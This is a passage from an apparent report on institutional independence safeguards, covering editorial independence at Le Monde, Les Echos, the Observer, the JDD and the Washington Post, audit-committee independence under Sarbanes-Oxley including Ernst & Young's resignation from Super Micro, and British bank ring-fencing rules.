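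*Le Monde left rudderless after staff fail to back owners' preferred editor* reports that the owners' nominee, Jérôme Fenoglio, got only 55 per cent of the vote in 2015. The owners put him forward again and asked staff to "consider again" his qualities, as the news site The Local reported. He won in June 2015 and secured another six years in 2021, according to Festival della TV's speaker biography, *Jérôme Fenoglio*. The ballot made the owners try again to persuade staff, but it did not stop them from getting the editor they wanted. The disagreement was mild, since the journalists had come within five points of approving him the first time.

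The next dispute began in 2018, when Pigasse sold 49 per cent of his stake to Daniel Křetínský, a Czech energy magnate, without telling the newsroom. Le Monde's journalists learned of the sale from a tip to their reporter on the Czech Republic. They feared that Křetínský, who part-owned a pipeline carrying Russian gas, would buy the rest and use the paper to promote his businesses. Their quarter of the shares did not let them prevent the sale. The owners promised an agreement that would let the independence body block new controlling shareholders, but did not sign it for almost a year.

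Columbia Journalism Review's *At Le Monde, journalists win a battle for editorial independence* (2019) describes how the journalists got Niel and Pigasse to sign the agreement. The journalists' representatives set a two-week deadline and threatened legal action, more than 460 journalists signed an open letter in the paper, and more than 500 public figures, including Edward Snowden and Salman Rushdie, signed another. Křetínský had objected to the terms as "unreasonable from an economic point of view", according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Prague Business Journal.

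The right they won is a limited veto. If a shareholder wants to sell most of a stake to someone the independence body dislikes, the body can block the sale for six months while it looks for another buyer. If it finds none, the original sale can go ahead. The right is most useful when the paper is healthy and other buyers exist, as in 2019, when Le Monde was making money. It might have achieved little in 2010.

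Niel also had reasons to sign. Křetínský had hoped to buy Pigasse's whole stake, which would have made him the largest individual shareholder alongside Niel, and Niel had been among those urging Pigasse to be careful. Niel gave up less by agreeing to a rule that obstructed a rival than an owner planning to sell would have. The quarter stake and the terms of the 2010 sale gave the journalists grounds to threaten legal action, but they won through public pressure on two owners who were at odds.

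Le Monde's protections have grown since. Niel bought Křetínský's shares and put them, along with his own, into a non-profit fund whose statutes bar it from selling its shares in the paper's parent company. TheWrap's *Le Monde Acquired by Press Protection Endowment Fund* reports that the fund took 99.9 per cent of Niel's holding company. In 2023 the group's publishing companies also gave their newsrooms a veto over dismissing a director mid-term. A director could still agree to leave, but the journalists would then vote on the successor.

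Niel's gift has limits, because he appoints four of the fund's six board members. But the arrangement held against Bergé's heir, Madison Cox, who fought it in court because shares in a paper that nobody can take over are worth less. Cox lost in January 2025, according to *Groupe Le Monde* (2025), an ownership chart by the French media-watch organisation OJIM.

At Les Echos, France's main business daily, the journalists also vote on the owner's choice of editor. The luxury group LVMH, controlled by Bernard Arnault, bought the paper in 2007 after hard bargaining over guarantees of independence. In March 2023 the company announced that Nicolas Barré, editor for ten years, was leaving. According to the fashion newsletter Miss Tweed, LVMH said he was taking a new role at the paper's parent company but did not specify it. A month earlier Les Echos had reported that French tax police raided LVMH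 in 2019. The Société des journalistes des Echos (2023), the journalists' association, called the departure a brutal eviction by the shareholder that contradicted the 2007 guarantees, and its members withheld their bylines for a day.

No one has shown that the tax story cost Barré his job, and the paper did print it. The vote could not settle the question because it covered the appointment of an editor, and LVMH was arranging Barré's departure. He had no more protection than Harold Evans. Le Monde's newsroom obtained its veto over dismissals the year Barré left.

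### When the guardian is the owner

The Scott Trust owns The Guardian and exists to protect its independence, so the paper has no commercial proprietor to resist. The trust also owned The Observer, a Sunday title, from 1993. In 2024 it proposed to sell The Observer to Tortoise Media, a news start-up led by James Harding, whom News Corporation had eased out of The Times in 2012.

Some 500 Guardian and Observer journalists planned to strike for 48 hours that December over the sale. Hours before they began, the trust's chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, made new promises about The Observer's future but pressed on with the sale (Ponsford, 2024, *Guardian strike*). The union branch said that 93 per cent of members had backed the action and that the trust approved the sale while they were still on strike (London Freelance Branch, *Guardian and Observer NUJ branch statement*). The email announcing the decision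 referred to criteria that Sunde had set out earlier that week and said, "I believe they have now been met" (Phillips, 2024, *Staff react with fury to the Observer sale*).

The trust was the seller, and it had also chosen the criteria and decided whether the deal met them. The staff had no vote, and no other body was responsible for representing The Observer. The trust did bargain on the paper's behalf. *Sale of Observer newspaper to Tortoise Media agreed* (Jones and Saker-Clark, 2024) reported £25 million of new investment, a commitment to keep printing on Sundays, and a stake in Tortoise for the trust, with a seat on its editorial and commercial boards. Tortoise also promised to meet the key employment terms, according to ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*. The strike threat probably helped secure some of these terms, since Sunde made the new promises on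 the eve of the strike.

The trust's purpose is to secure The Guardian, and selling The Observer, a second paper that needed money, may have served that purpose. This is a fair defence of the sale, but it shows how much depends on the wording of a trust's purpose. The trust protects The Guardian very well from outside owners, because there are no outside shareholders to buy it out. The Observer's journalists needed protection from the trust itself, and the structure did not provide it.

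### Strikes, resignations and cancelled subscriptions

Journalists without shares or votes can still stop work or leave, and readers can stop paying. In 2023 Vincent Bolloré, a billionaire known for moving the outlets he buys to the right, was taking over the Lagardère group, which owned France's largest Sunday paper, Le Journal du Dimanche. That summer management named Geoffroy Lejeune as editor of the paper, which was known for its centrist politics. The magazine Valeurs Actuelles had been convicted of racist hate speech under his leadership (International IDEA, 2023).

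Almost the entire staff walked out. Olivier Véran, the government's spokesman, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that 99 per cent had voted to strike and 98 per cent to continue. He added that the state should not interfere in a private newspaper's choice of editor. The strike became the longest in the French media since 1975, and the owner lost several issues of the paper. The Local (2023) reported that it ended on 1 August, with Lejeune taking over. Readers, academics and politicians supported the staff at least as visibly as at Le Monde, but the owner was willing to lose issues and staff to get the editor he wanted.

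Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of The Washington Post, faced a much larger backlash. On 25 October 2024, eleven days before the presidential election, the paper's publisher announced that it would no longer endorse presidential candidates. Its editorial writers had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. The Post's own reporters attributed the decision to Bezos, who defended it in a column as a way to win back public trust. Three members of the editorial board stepped down from the board, and two prominent columnists resigned. NPR, the American public radio network, reported that more than 200,000 people had cancelled digital subscriptions by the following Monday, about 8 per cent of the paper's paid circulation.

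Bezos did not reverse the decision. In February 2025 he went further and told staff that the opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets every day and leave opposing views to other publications. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned rather than carry this out. NPR reported another 75,000 cancellations within two days. In March Ruth Marcus, a longtime columnist, left after the publisher refused to run her column criticising the change.

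American newspaper owners have traditionally had the last word on editorials, so Bezos broke no firewall. The news staff reported on his role in the first decision, which suggests that the separation between news and opinion still held. But the episode is a good test of whether an owner's wish to keep readers can replace a formal protection. Losing perhaps a quarter of a million subscribers did not restrain Bezos, who could afford the loss, and the cancellations took money from the newsroom that readers wanted to defend. The resignations, as at Le Journal du Dimanche, mostly removed the people who disagreed with the owner. The prospect of such losses may still deter owners who have less money or care less about the decision.

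### What the European Media Freedom Act adds

The European Union has tried to write some of these protections into law. Its Media Freedom Act, a regulation that has applied generally since August 2025, requires news companies to disclose their owners and to take the measures they consider appropriate to guarantee editorial independence. Those measures should aim to let editors decide freely within the outlet's established editorial line, and to reveal conflicts of interest.

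This duty is modest because the company, which the owner normally controls, chooses the measures. It protects decisions made within the editorial line but does not settle who may change that line, which was the main dispute at Le Journal du Dimanche. Journalists could argue that a line imposed overnight by a new owner is not an established one, but a court would have to agree.

Article 22, the Act's other relevant rule, requires each member state to have a procedure for assessing how a media merger would affect pluralism and editorial independence. That would give journalists an outside enforcer before a new owner arrives, which is when a firewall is easiest to negotiate. But the procedure has to exist in national law. IPI's *France* (2026), a statement by the International Press Institute and other press-freedom groups, reported in June 2026 that France still had none, and that its broadcasting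 regulator had no mandate over print. Ferrari's *Media mergers in Belgium, France expose gaps in EU plurality rules* (2026) reported that Belgian authorities were also struggling to apply the test to the merger of two newspapers, Le Soir and La Libre Belgique. Hungary has asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the whole Act, and the case was still pending in January 2026, according to Liberties' *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026).

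French journalists tried to use Article 22 against LVMH, an owner they already knew. In December 2025, as the company was about to buy the business magazine Challenges and two science titles, Reporters Without Borders and two unions asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to make the government apply the article. The court refused on 27 July 2026, holding that only parliament could create the procedure and that judges could not force the government to propose a law, according to SNJ-CGT's *Concentration des médias* (2026), a statement by one of the unions.

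By then LVMH had owned Challenges for seven months. The new management had terminated the magazine's editorial charter, which the union called a pillar of its independence. Nearly half of the group's journalists had left or were about to leave. French law makes leaving easier by letting journalists resign with severance pay when their publication changes hands.

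## What gives an audit committee power over the executives it oversees?

Since 2002, US law has put the audit committee, not the executives, in charge of hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. If the auditor resigns, the company must tell investors within four business days, and it cannot publish audited accounts until another accounting firm agrees to take over. By contrast, an owner can fill an editor's job the day after the editor resigns. Few other firewalls are required by law at almost every large company, so researchers can compare many companies instead of relying on a few well-known disputes.

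### Why executives may want a different auditor

Executives prepare a company's accounts, and an external auditor, usually a large accounting firm, checks them and publishes an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Auditors check a sample of transactions, ask banks to confirm balances, count stock, and test the internal controls, which are procedures meant to catch mistakes and fraud, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment. They also rely on written statements from the executives, such as an assurance that the company has disclosed every deal with the chief executive's relatives, and they cannot finish the audit if they stop believing those statements.

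A company pays for its own audit. Before 2002 the chief financial officer often chose the audit firm and negotiated its fee, so a firm that questioned last quarter's sales was arguing with the person who would decide whether to keep it. Executives can also use ordinary reasons for changing auditors, such as high fees or slow work, as cover for getting rid of one who asks awkward questions.

The best-studied dispute between auditors and executives is over the going-concern opinion. Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they will stay in business. An auditor with substantial doubt that a company can survive the next year has to include a warning in the audit report. Lenders may then call in their loans and suppliers may demand cash in advance, so executives can argue, sometimes correctly, that the warning will make the company fail. Researchers study these opinions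 because anyone can look up whether an auditor gave one, whereas most disagreements about accounts stay private. Studies have found that only about half of bankrupt companies had received a warning beforehand, although some companies collapse too suddenly for any auditor to predict it.

### What section 301 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 301, reproduced in Fulcrum's *Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley*, sets requirements for audit committees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, must make the stock exchanges refuse to list any company that does not comply, after giving it a chance to correct the defect. The SEC adopted the rules for this on 9 April 2003, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for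 Audit Committee Independence*. Delisting is a blunt penalty because it hurts the shareholders the rule is supposed to protect.

Every member of the committee must be an independent director under a stricter test than the exchanges' general one. A member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company, however small, beyond pay for serving as a director. A member also may not be an "affiliated person", which excludes a controlling shareholder and her executives. If the care-home owner's newspaper were listed, she could not sit on its audit committee, but she could still elect the directors from whom the board picks the committee.

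The audit committee appoints the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work, including any disagreement with the executives about the accounts. The auditor reports directly to the committee. This goes further than the consent right at The Wall Street Journal, where the company proposes an editor and the special committee approves or rejects the choice. An audit committee chooses the auditor itself, so a finance chief who wants a new one has to persuade the committee.

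PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78j–1*, a summary of current law, also lists the committee's right to hire outside advisers and the company's duty to fund them and the auditor. The committee decides how much funding is appropriate, so the finance chief cannot block an investigation by withholding money. The committee must also have a way for employees to report accounting concerns anonymously, so a clerk who sees a forged invoice can reach the committee without going through the people who forged it. The channel covers only accounting and auditing, so it would not help a safety tester at an AI company who was worried about a model.

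Other parts of the Act protect the auditor's independence. The lead partner on an audit must rotate off after five years, and someone who has worked on a company's audit cannot become its chief executive or finance chief for at least a year afterward. The contents page of the official text on GovInfo also lists a section on improper influence over audits.

Section 301 gives the committee no power over the jobs of the executives it oversees. The full board appoints and dismisses the finance chief, and the committee doesn't choose its own successors.

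### Why an auditor's departure is hard to keep quiet

The SEC required companies to report changes of auditor long before 2002. The company must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, whether the audit committee approved the change, and whether the company and the auditor had disagreed in the past two financial years about accounting or the scope of the audit. It must also disclose whether the auditor had warned that it could no longer rely on the executives' statements. The company must then publish a letter from the former auditor stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

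Harold Evans and Marcus Brauchli could leave on private terms, but a company cannot pay its auditor to keep a disagreement out of the filing that reports the auditor's departure. Executives who replace an auditor after a disagreement have to describe it to investors and to every accounting firm they approach next. This disclosure rule works less well when the disagreement never becomes explicit, because there is nothing to report if the finance chief hints that this year's fee looks high and the auditor gives way.

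### Do independent committees protect auditors?

Before the Act, many audit committees included people with ties to the company. *Audit Committee Composition and Auditor Reporting* (2000), by Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal, examined which American companies in financial distress in 1994 received a going-concern warning from their auditors. Companies were less likely to receive one if their committees had a larger share of affiliated directors, such as former employees, relatives of executives or paid advisers.

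Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, examined first-time going-concern reports issued by the six largest accounting firms between 1988 and 1999 and checked which companies then dismissed the auditor. Companies were less likely to do so when the audit committee was more independent and its members had more governance expertise and owned less of the company's stock. The stock finding raises a problem for the common advice to pay directors in stock so that they think like owners. A going-concern warning can halve the value of a director's shares, which makes the auditor who issued it an obvious target for retaliation.

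In a companion study of distressed companies, *Audit Committee Independence and Disclosure*, Carcello and Neal (2003) also found that companies with a higher percentage of affiliated directors on their audit committees discussed their chances of survival more optimistically, both in the notes to the accounts and in management's commentary.

These results fit the theory behind section 301, but they don't establish that independent committees protected the auditors. A chief executive who is comfortable with scrutiny will probably recruit outsiders to the committee and also keep the auditor after bad news. A domineering founder may fill the committee with friends and change auditors often. Companies with independent committees would then dismiss their auditors less often even if no committee had ever stopped a dismissal. Directors with good reputations can also choose which boards to join, and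 may avoid companies likely to fall out with their auditors. Researchers can adjust for a company's size, debts and losses, but they have no measure of the chief executive's temperament.

The dismissal study is also limited because it includes only warnings that auditors issued. An auditor that expects to be dismissed may decide not to issue one, much as a reporter may drop a story that the proprietor would hate. The 2000 study partly avoids this problem because it starts with companies in distress, whether or not they received a warning.

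Sarbanes-Oxley made it harder to compare audit committees because it required every listed company to have an independent one. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality*, a study of going-concern opinions after the Act, found no significant association between a committee's characteristics, including its members' accounting expertise, and the likelihood of a going-concern warning. Nor was expertise associated with fewer auditor dismissals after a warning. These findings contrast with the earlier literature. The Act may have raised all committees to roughly the same standard, leaving too little variation for a study to detect an effect. Or the earlier correlation may have come from the kind of company that chose independent directors voluntarily, and disappeared once every listed company had to have them.

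A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two, because too much else changed in 2002. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed that year, which frightened the remaining firms, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a new body to inspect them. Auditors may have become more willing to challenge executives regardless of what their clients' committees did.

Companies still look for milder audit opinions, a practice known as opinion shopping. It is hard to detect, since a company that changes auditors and then gets a clean report may simply have recovered. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), a study of British companies, Clive Lennox estimated each company's chance of a bad report if it kept its auditor and if it switched. If companies tend to switch when that lowers the chance of a bad report, and to stay when switching would raise it, they are choosing their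 auditors for the opinion. Lennox found that they were, and that they would have received bad reports more often had they made the opposite choice.

Newton, Persellin, Wang and Wilkins applied the same idea to American companies after the Act in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (2016). They studied auditors' opinions on internal controls instead of going-concern opinions, partly because an auditor who misses a bankruptcy risks an expensive lawsuit and so has little reason to be lenient. Companies succeeded in shopping for clean opinions on their controls, particularly where accounting firms competed hard for clients. Only the audit committee could legally hire auditors at these companies, so the committees were either doing the shopping or approving someone else's choice.

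### Who really chooses the auditor?

For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors at three of the four largest firms. The auditors thought audit committees had become much more active, knowledgeable and powerful since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but many still described management as a driving force in decisions to appoint or dismiss the auditor. This isn't very surprising, since committee members have other jobs and meet for a few days a year, while the finance chief deals with the audit team constantly and is the natural person to ask whether the auditors are any good. A committee can accept the finance chief's recommendation every time without breaking the law.

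The auditor's fee is a rough measure of whether the finance chief or the audit committee has more power, because finance chiefs usually want to cut it and committees worry more about the quality of the audit. Beck and Mauldin's *Who's Really in Charge?* (2014) examined fees during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when companies pressed auditors for discounts. Fees fell more at companies with powerful finance chiefs than at those with powerful audit committees. Every committee had the legal power to set the fee, but that power did not by itself determine how the committee used it.

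Friendships between committee members and the chief executive also matter, though the independence rules do not count them. In *The Audit Committee: Management Watchdog or Personal Friend of the CEO?* (2014), Bruynseels and Cardinaels separated these friendships from ties formed through professional networks. Companies with such friendships bought less auditing and manipulated their reported earnings more, and their auditors were less likely to issue going-concern warnings or report weak controls. The study found no harm from the professional ties.

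An audit committee's power also depends on who chose its members. Carcello, Neal, Palmrose and Scholz found in *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members* (2011) that companies with independent, expert audit committees corrected their published accounts less often, but only where the chief executive had not been involved in choosing the board. Because a company with a majority shareholder needs no independent nominating committee, its audit committee can satisfy section 301 even if the executive whose figures it checks chose its members.

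All of this evidence is also correlational, and chief executives who appoint friends probably differ from others in many ways. But the findings are consistent with each other and with what the auditors told their interviewers.

### Ernst & Young leaves Super Micro

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company, builds servers for AI data centres. Charles Liang, its chairman and chief executive, founded it with his wife, Sara Liu, and Wally Liaw, and all three sat on the board in 2024. In 2017 the audit committee investigated how the company recorded its sales, and several people resigned afterwards, including the finance chief. The SEC later charged the company and the former finance chief over the company's accounting, and Super Micro paid $17.5 million to settle in 2020.

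In late July 2024 its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), told the audit committee that it had concerns about governance, internal controls and whether the company was telling EY everything. EY also warned that the annual report might be late. The board responded in August by appointing a new director, the lawyer Susie Giordano, as the only member of a special committee to investigate. Giordano hired the law firm Cooley and a firm of forensic accountants, and gave EY interim findings on 2 October.

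EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor on 24 October, and the company had to publish the reasons six days later. TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant* reproduces much of the filing. EY wrote that it could no longer "rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations" and was unwilling to be associated with the accounts. It had also questioned whether the audit committee and the board were able and willing to act independently of the chief executive. Shares fell 33 per cent, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*.

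Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* called EY's language remarkably strong, though much of it follows the SEC's disclosure rule, which requires a company to report when its auditor can no longer rely on management's representations. Unusually, EY said it could not rely on the audit committee's representations either. Under section 301, the committee is where an auditor who distrusts the executives is supposed to turn.

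Super Micro Computer's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed on 2 December, reported the special committee's findings. Over three months, Cooley's lawyers spent more than 9,000 hours on the review and the accountants more than 2,500. They interviewed 68 people, checked 52 sales and examined 11 export transactions that EY had singled out. Giordano found no misconduct by management, had no reservations about the independence of any audit committee member, and concluded that the facts did not support EY's resignation.

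The same filing contains a finding that supports EY's complaint about incomplete information. The company had rehired nine people who left after the 2017 investigation, and on some occasions had not promptly told the audit committee, the auditor or both. In June 2024 it had also signed a consulting contract with the former finance chief without telling EY first. Giordano put the main responsibility for these lapses on David Weigand, who was both finance chief and head of compliance, though she found no bad faith. EY had therefore lacked some information that mattered. The audit committee had lacked some of it too, and even independent directors cannot act on a rehiring they don't know about.

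Outside experts disagreed about the report. David Weber, who runs a forensic accounting programme at Salisbury University, told CFO Dive, a trade news site, that the company had "whitewashed the allegations" and should publish the full findings. He noted that lawyers had done most of the work, and that a lawyer's duty is to the client, whereas an accountant must be objective. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors, which advises large investors on corporate governance, thought the investigation looked solid on its face and that some errors were more about process than substance.

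Supermicro filed its overdue accounts on 25 February 2025 without restating any earlier figures (Supermicro, 2025). That counts in Giordano's favour, since EY's departure had raised the possibility that the figures were wrong. But the company's new auditor, BDO, gave an adverse opinion on its internal controls. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that this means a high risk that the controls would miss a material error, which is much less serious than an actual error. EY seems to have been right about the controls, and the special committee about the figures. Nobody outside the company has publicly settled whether the audit committee was independent of Liang, and the only published answer came from a director whom Liang's board had appointed for the purpose.

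### What the investigation did not change

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Liaw with conspiring to smuggle to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips that need an export licence. He had left the company during the earlier accounting investigation, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. Gerut (2026) pointed out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that, judging by the dates in the case, the alleged scheme was running while Giordano investigated. Giordano had seen no evidence that anyone at the company tried to get round export controls.

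If a jury convicts Liaw, the review will have missed a crime by a member of the board that received its report. A conviction would not show that Giordano was dishonest or that EY foresaw the scheme, since the published part of EY's letter was about trust in the company's statements. Giordano checked a small set of exports, collected emails from 34 people and relied partly on earlier work by the company's other lawyers. A review of a sample can clear only what it examined, but the company presented hers as clearing management.

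After the indictment, the company's independent directors ran another investigation, led by Scott Angel, the lead independent director, and Tally Liu, chair of the same audit committee whose independence EY had doubted (Supermicro, 2026). The investigation found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged smuggling. Prosecutors and the SEC have sent the company subpoenas. A private lawsuit has had less effect so far. A federal judge in California dismissed, for now, shareholders' claims that the company had violated its earlier settlement with the SEC, according to Law360's *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations*.

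EY's resignation cut Super Micro's market value by a third. The company also needed a new auditor before it could file its accounts and keep its listing on Nasdaq, which had already delisted it once. That was far more pressure than any departing editor put on Murdoch. But the pressure eased quickly, because BDO took the job within weeks and the shares rose about 11 per cent on the day the special committee's findings came out.

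The slowest change was replacing Weigand. Giordano had recommended that the company appoint a more experienced finance chief "at the soonest practicable time", and in November 2024 the board accepted this and promised to start looking immediately. It appointed a chief accounting officer at once, choosing the company's corporate controller since 2018, but Weigand stayed for almost two more years. His successor, Mark Long, started on 14 October 2026 (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*). Giordano's special committee had made recommendations and left the board to carry them out, whereas those at the newspaper group Hollinger and the broadcaster CBS went to court against controlling shareholders. Section 301 would have let the audit committee replace EY without asking Weigand, but it gave the committee no power to remove him.

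## How are ring-fenced banks kept independent of their parents, and what happened under pressure?

British banking law puts a firewall around a whole business, whereas an audit committee has authority over one contract. Since 1 January 2019 the largest high-street banks have had to keep their everyday banking in a separate company, the ring-fenced bank. It has its own board, though the parent still owns the shares. The group's investment bank, which trades securities and deals with other financial firms, is a separate sister company. Five groups have a ring-fenced bank: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. The rules first covered groups with more than £25 billion of deposits from households and small businesses, and the government raised the threshold to £35 billion in 2025.

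### Why Britain separated deposits from trading

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the same company could hold people's wages and bet on bond prices. Large enough trading losses would have stopped card payments too, so governments felt they had to rescue the whole bank. Investors expected this, so they lent to big banks at lower rates. In 2011 a commission chaired by the economist Sir John Vickers recommended a ring-fence between the two businesses, and Parliament passed the law in 2013. A British retail bank and an investment bank may still have the same owner, whereas the American Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 had split the two businesses completely.

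The parent has an ongoing financial incentive to use the ring-fenced bank's deposits elsewhere in the group. According to research cited in HM Treasury's 2026 review of the regime, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than market funding between 2010 and 2019. At that difference, an investment bank that could replace £10 billion of market funding with its sister bank's deposits would save around £70 million a year.

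Part 9B of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* is the legal basis for ring-fencing. Its section *Ring-fencing rules* requires the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, to ensure "as far as reasonably practicable" that a ring-fenced bank can take decisions independently of its group. The bank must also be able to carry on if another company in the group becomes insolvent. The PRA must make rules on several specified subjects, including board membership, dividends and contracts within the group.

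### A parent asks for a dividend

Suppose a group's investment bank has lost £3 billion and the parent needs cash. The retail bank has had a good year. It has £20 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and the rules require at least £17 billion. The parent asks it for a £2 billion dividend.

The £2 billion request goes to the retail bank's board. Some of the directors must be independent of the rest of the group, and the bank has to identify and manage conflicts of interest among its senior managers. It also needs its own risk and internal audit departments. The directors who chair its risk, audit and nomination committees may not chair the equivalent committees at the investment bank, so the person who examines the request is not also responsible for the shortfall it would cover.

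The directors next have to check how much the bank can pay. The PRA sets conditions for payments to the group, and it applies the capital rules to the retail bank and its subsidiaries as if they were not part of a larger group. A £2 billion dividend would leave £18 billion of capital, which meets the requirement, while a £4 billion dividend would take the bank below it. The rules therefore limit the size of the dividend, but the board decides whether to pay one within that limit. The directors could reasonably refuse a dividend that the rules allow if they expected a recession to cost the bank £2 billion in bad loans.

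If they refused, the parent might ask the retail bank to lend the £2 billion to the investment bank instead. A ring-fenced bank must deal with the rest of its group at arm's length, on the terms it would give an unconnected company. An outside lender would want a high interest rate and good security from a firm that had just lost £3 billion, or might not lend at all. The retail bank would also have to hold capital against the loan. Other rules forbid the retail bank to offset debts across the fence or to depend on the investment bank for income. These rules do little to restrict the dividend itself, because a bank doesn't pay dividends to unconnected companies.

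A parent might gain leverage over its retail bank if the group's investment bank ran the retail bank's computers. The shared-services rules address this by letting a ring-fenced bank buy regular services from its group only if the supplier is inside the fence or is a company that only provides services. For services connected with deposits, the contract must not let the supplier stop or change them because another group company is in trouble. The PRA wrote these rules with insolvency in mind, but they also make it harder for a parent to pressure the retail bank in a dispute.

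The directors can still agree to the £2 billion. The rules give them information and respectable grounds for refusing, but whether they refuse depends on whom they fear.

### Who the directors answer to

Thom Wetzer, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, argued in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Faulty Governance of Ring-Fenced Banks in the UK* that independent directors would be afraid of the parent. Ring-fencing added requirements to ordinary company law without replacing it, so the parent still hires these directors and can dismiss them at will. In the example, the parent could accept the board's refusal in March and replace the chair in April.

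Wetzer thought this mattered because rules cannot settle every case. A ring-fenced bank may not trade on its own account, for instance, but it may use some of the same financial contracts to protect itself against changes in interest rates or currencies, which is called hedging. It is very hard to define in advance where hedging ends and speculation begins. The people who make that judgement inside the bank are appointed by a company that may profit if they are lenient.

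Wetzer saw a partial remedy in the Senior Managers Regime, under which directors of a ring-fenced bank share responsibility for keeping the fence intact. Regulators can enforce that responsibility themselves, whereas ordinary directors' duties are usually enforced by the company or its shareholders, and here the shareholder is the parent. But he warned that harsh enforcement might deter people from becoming directors, while timid enforcement would leave the fence weak. The regulator can also split a retail bank from its group if the group keeps undermining the fence, but Wetzer doubted that it could be relied on to do this to one of the country's largest institutions.

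The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has not disputed that parents can replace directors, but it argues in its *Review of ring-fencing rules* (2023) that detailed governance rules let supervisors check the separation for themselves. One bank had proposed replacing these rules with a short set of principles. The PRA declined because supervisors would then find it difficult to monitor and enforce separate decision-making.

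This is a good answer to a parent that breaks a rule, but a less convincing one for the £2 billion dividend, which the board can lawfully approve or refuse. The parent needs the PRA's approval for a new chair, which gives the supervisor an occasion to ask why the old one left. Harold Evans and Marcus Brauchli had no such supervisor when their owners eased them out. But the supervisor has to be suspicious enough to ask, and the departing chair may have signed a polite statement giving another reason for leaving.

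### What the supervisors found

The law requires the PRA to review its ring-fencing rules every five years, and the first review went to Parliament in January 2024. The PRA concluded that most rules were working satisfactorily.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can waive or modify a rule for an individual bank when, for example, the rule would be unduly burdensome. It had modified at least some governance rules for every ring-fenced group, and each chapter on boards, risk, audit, staffing and pay had at least one modification. The PRA called this "arguably a strength". A bank that wants a modification renewed has to explain its arrangements again, so supervisors review them regularly. This argument has some merit, but the PRA also said it was open to granting modifications for longer, which would make those reviews less frequent. The independence of these banks therefore depends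 partly on private negotiation between each bank and its supervisor.

Breaches of the governance rules were very rare, apart from a handful under the chapter on staffing. Breaches of the shared-services rules were more common, mostly in 2019 and 2020, while the banks were getting used to them. There were relatively many breaches of the arm's-length rules, which the banks generally corrected quickly. The review does not report how many of these came from a parent pressing for better terms and how many from mistakes such as using the wrong price list.

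No ring-fenced bank's board is publicly known to have refused its parent anything. The PRA's account of the governance and arm's-length rules covers breaches, complaints and modifications, but no such dispute. Supervisors keep most of their dealings with banks confidential, so there may have been unreported refusals. The lack of known refusals could equally mean that boards and parents agree, or that boards give way early. No investment bank in any of the five groups has failed since 2019, so ring-fencing has not had to protect a retail bank from such a failure.

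There is better evidence that the financial limits constrain the parents. During the Treasury's recent review, some banks asked to move funding across the fence without holding capital against it, and some showed that their retail banks held surplus cash that the group could use more productively elsewhere. They would have had little reason to ask if the limits had no effect. Other banks worried that the change would damage depositors' confidence in the regime, and HM Treasury rejected it because it would make the two sides financially dependent on each other. These limits work mainly through amounts and prices, which a supervisor can check without knowing whether the directors would stand up to the parent.

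### What Britain plans to loosen

On 14 July 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed deleting the shared-services rules. Its consultation paper, *CP10/26* (2026), gives examples of the problems they cause: junior lawyers cannot work for both the ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group, and a retail bank cannot borrow its sister company's market-risk experts. The PRA thinks newer rules for all large banks do the same job more flexibly. Those rules let a bank share critical services if the contracts would survive a rescue or break-up of the group. The bank must map the services it depends on, and a group company that supplies them must hold enough liquid assets to cover a sixth of its annual overheads.

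The Prudential Regulation Authority would keep the arm's-length rules, so the retail bank would still have to pay a proper price for shared computers. This may well be adequate protection against a sister company's insolvency, and the paper's argument is almost entirely about insolvency. But a parent can also put pressure on the retail bank while the whole group is solvent, by giving its projects the lowest priority or moving its best technicians. The more the bank relies on the group for its daily work, the harder its board will find it to refuse the parent, even if every contract is sound.

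The consultation closed in October, and the PRA intends to settle the policy in 2027. It can do so by changing its own rulebook, without waiting for Parliament, according to *PRA Proposes Deletion of Shared Services Rules* (2026), a note by the law firm Linklaters.

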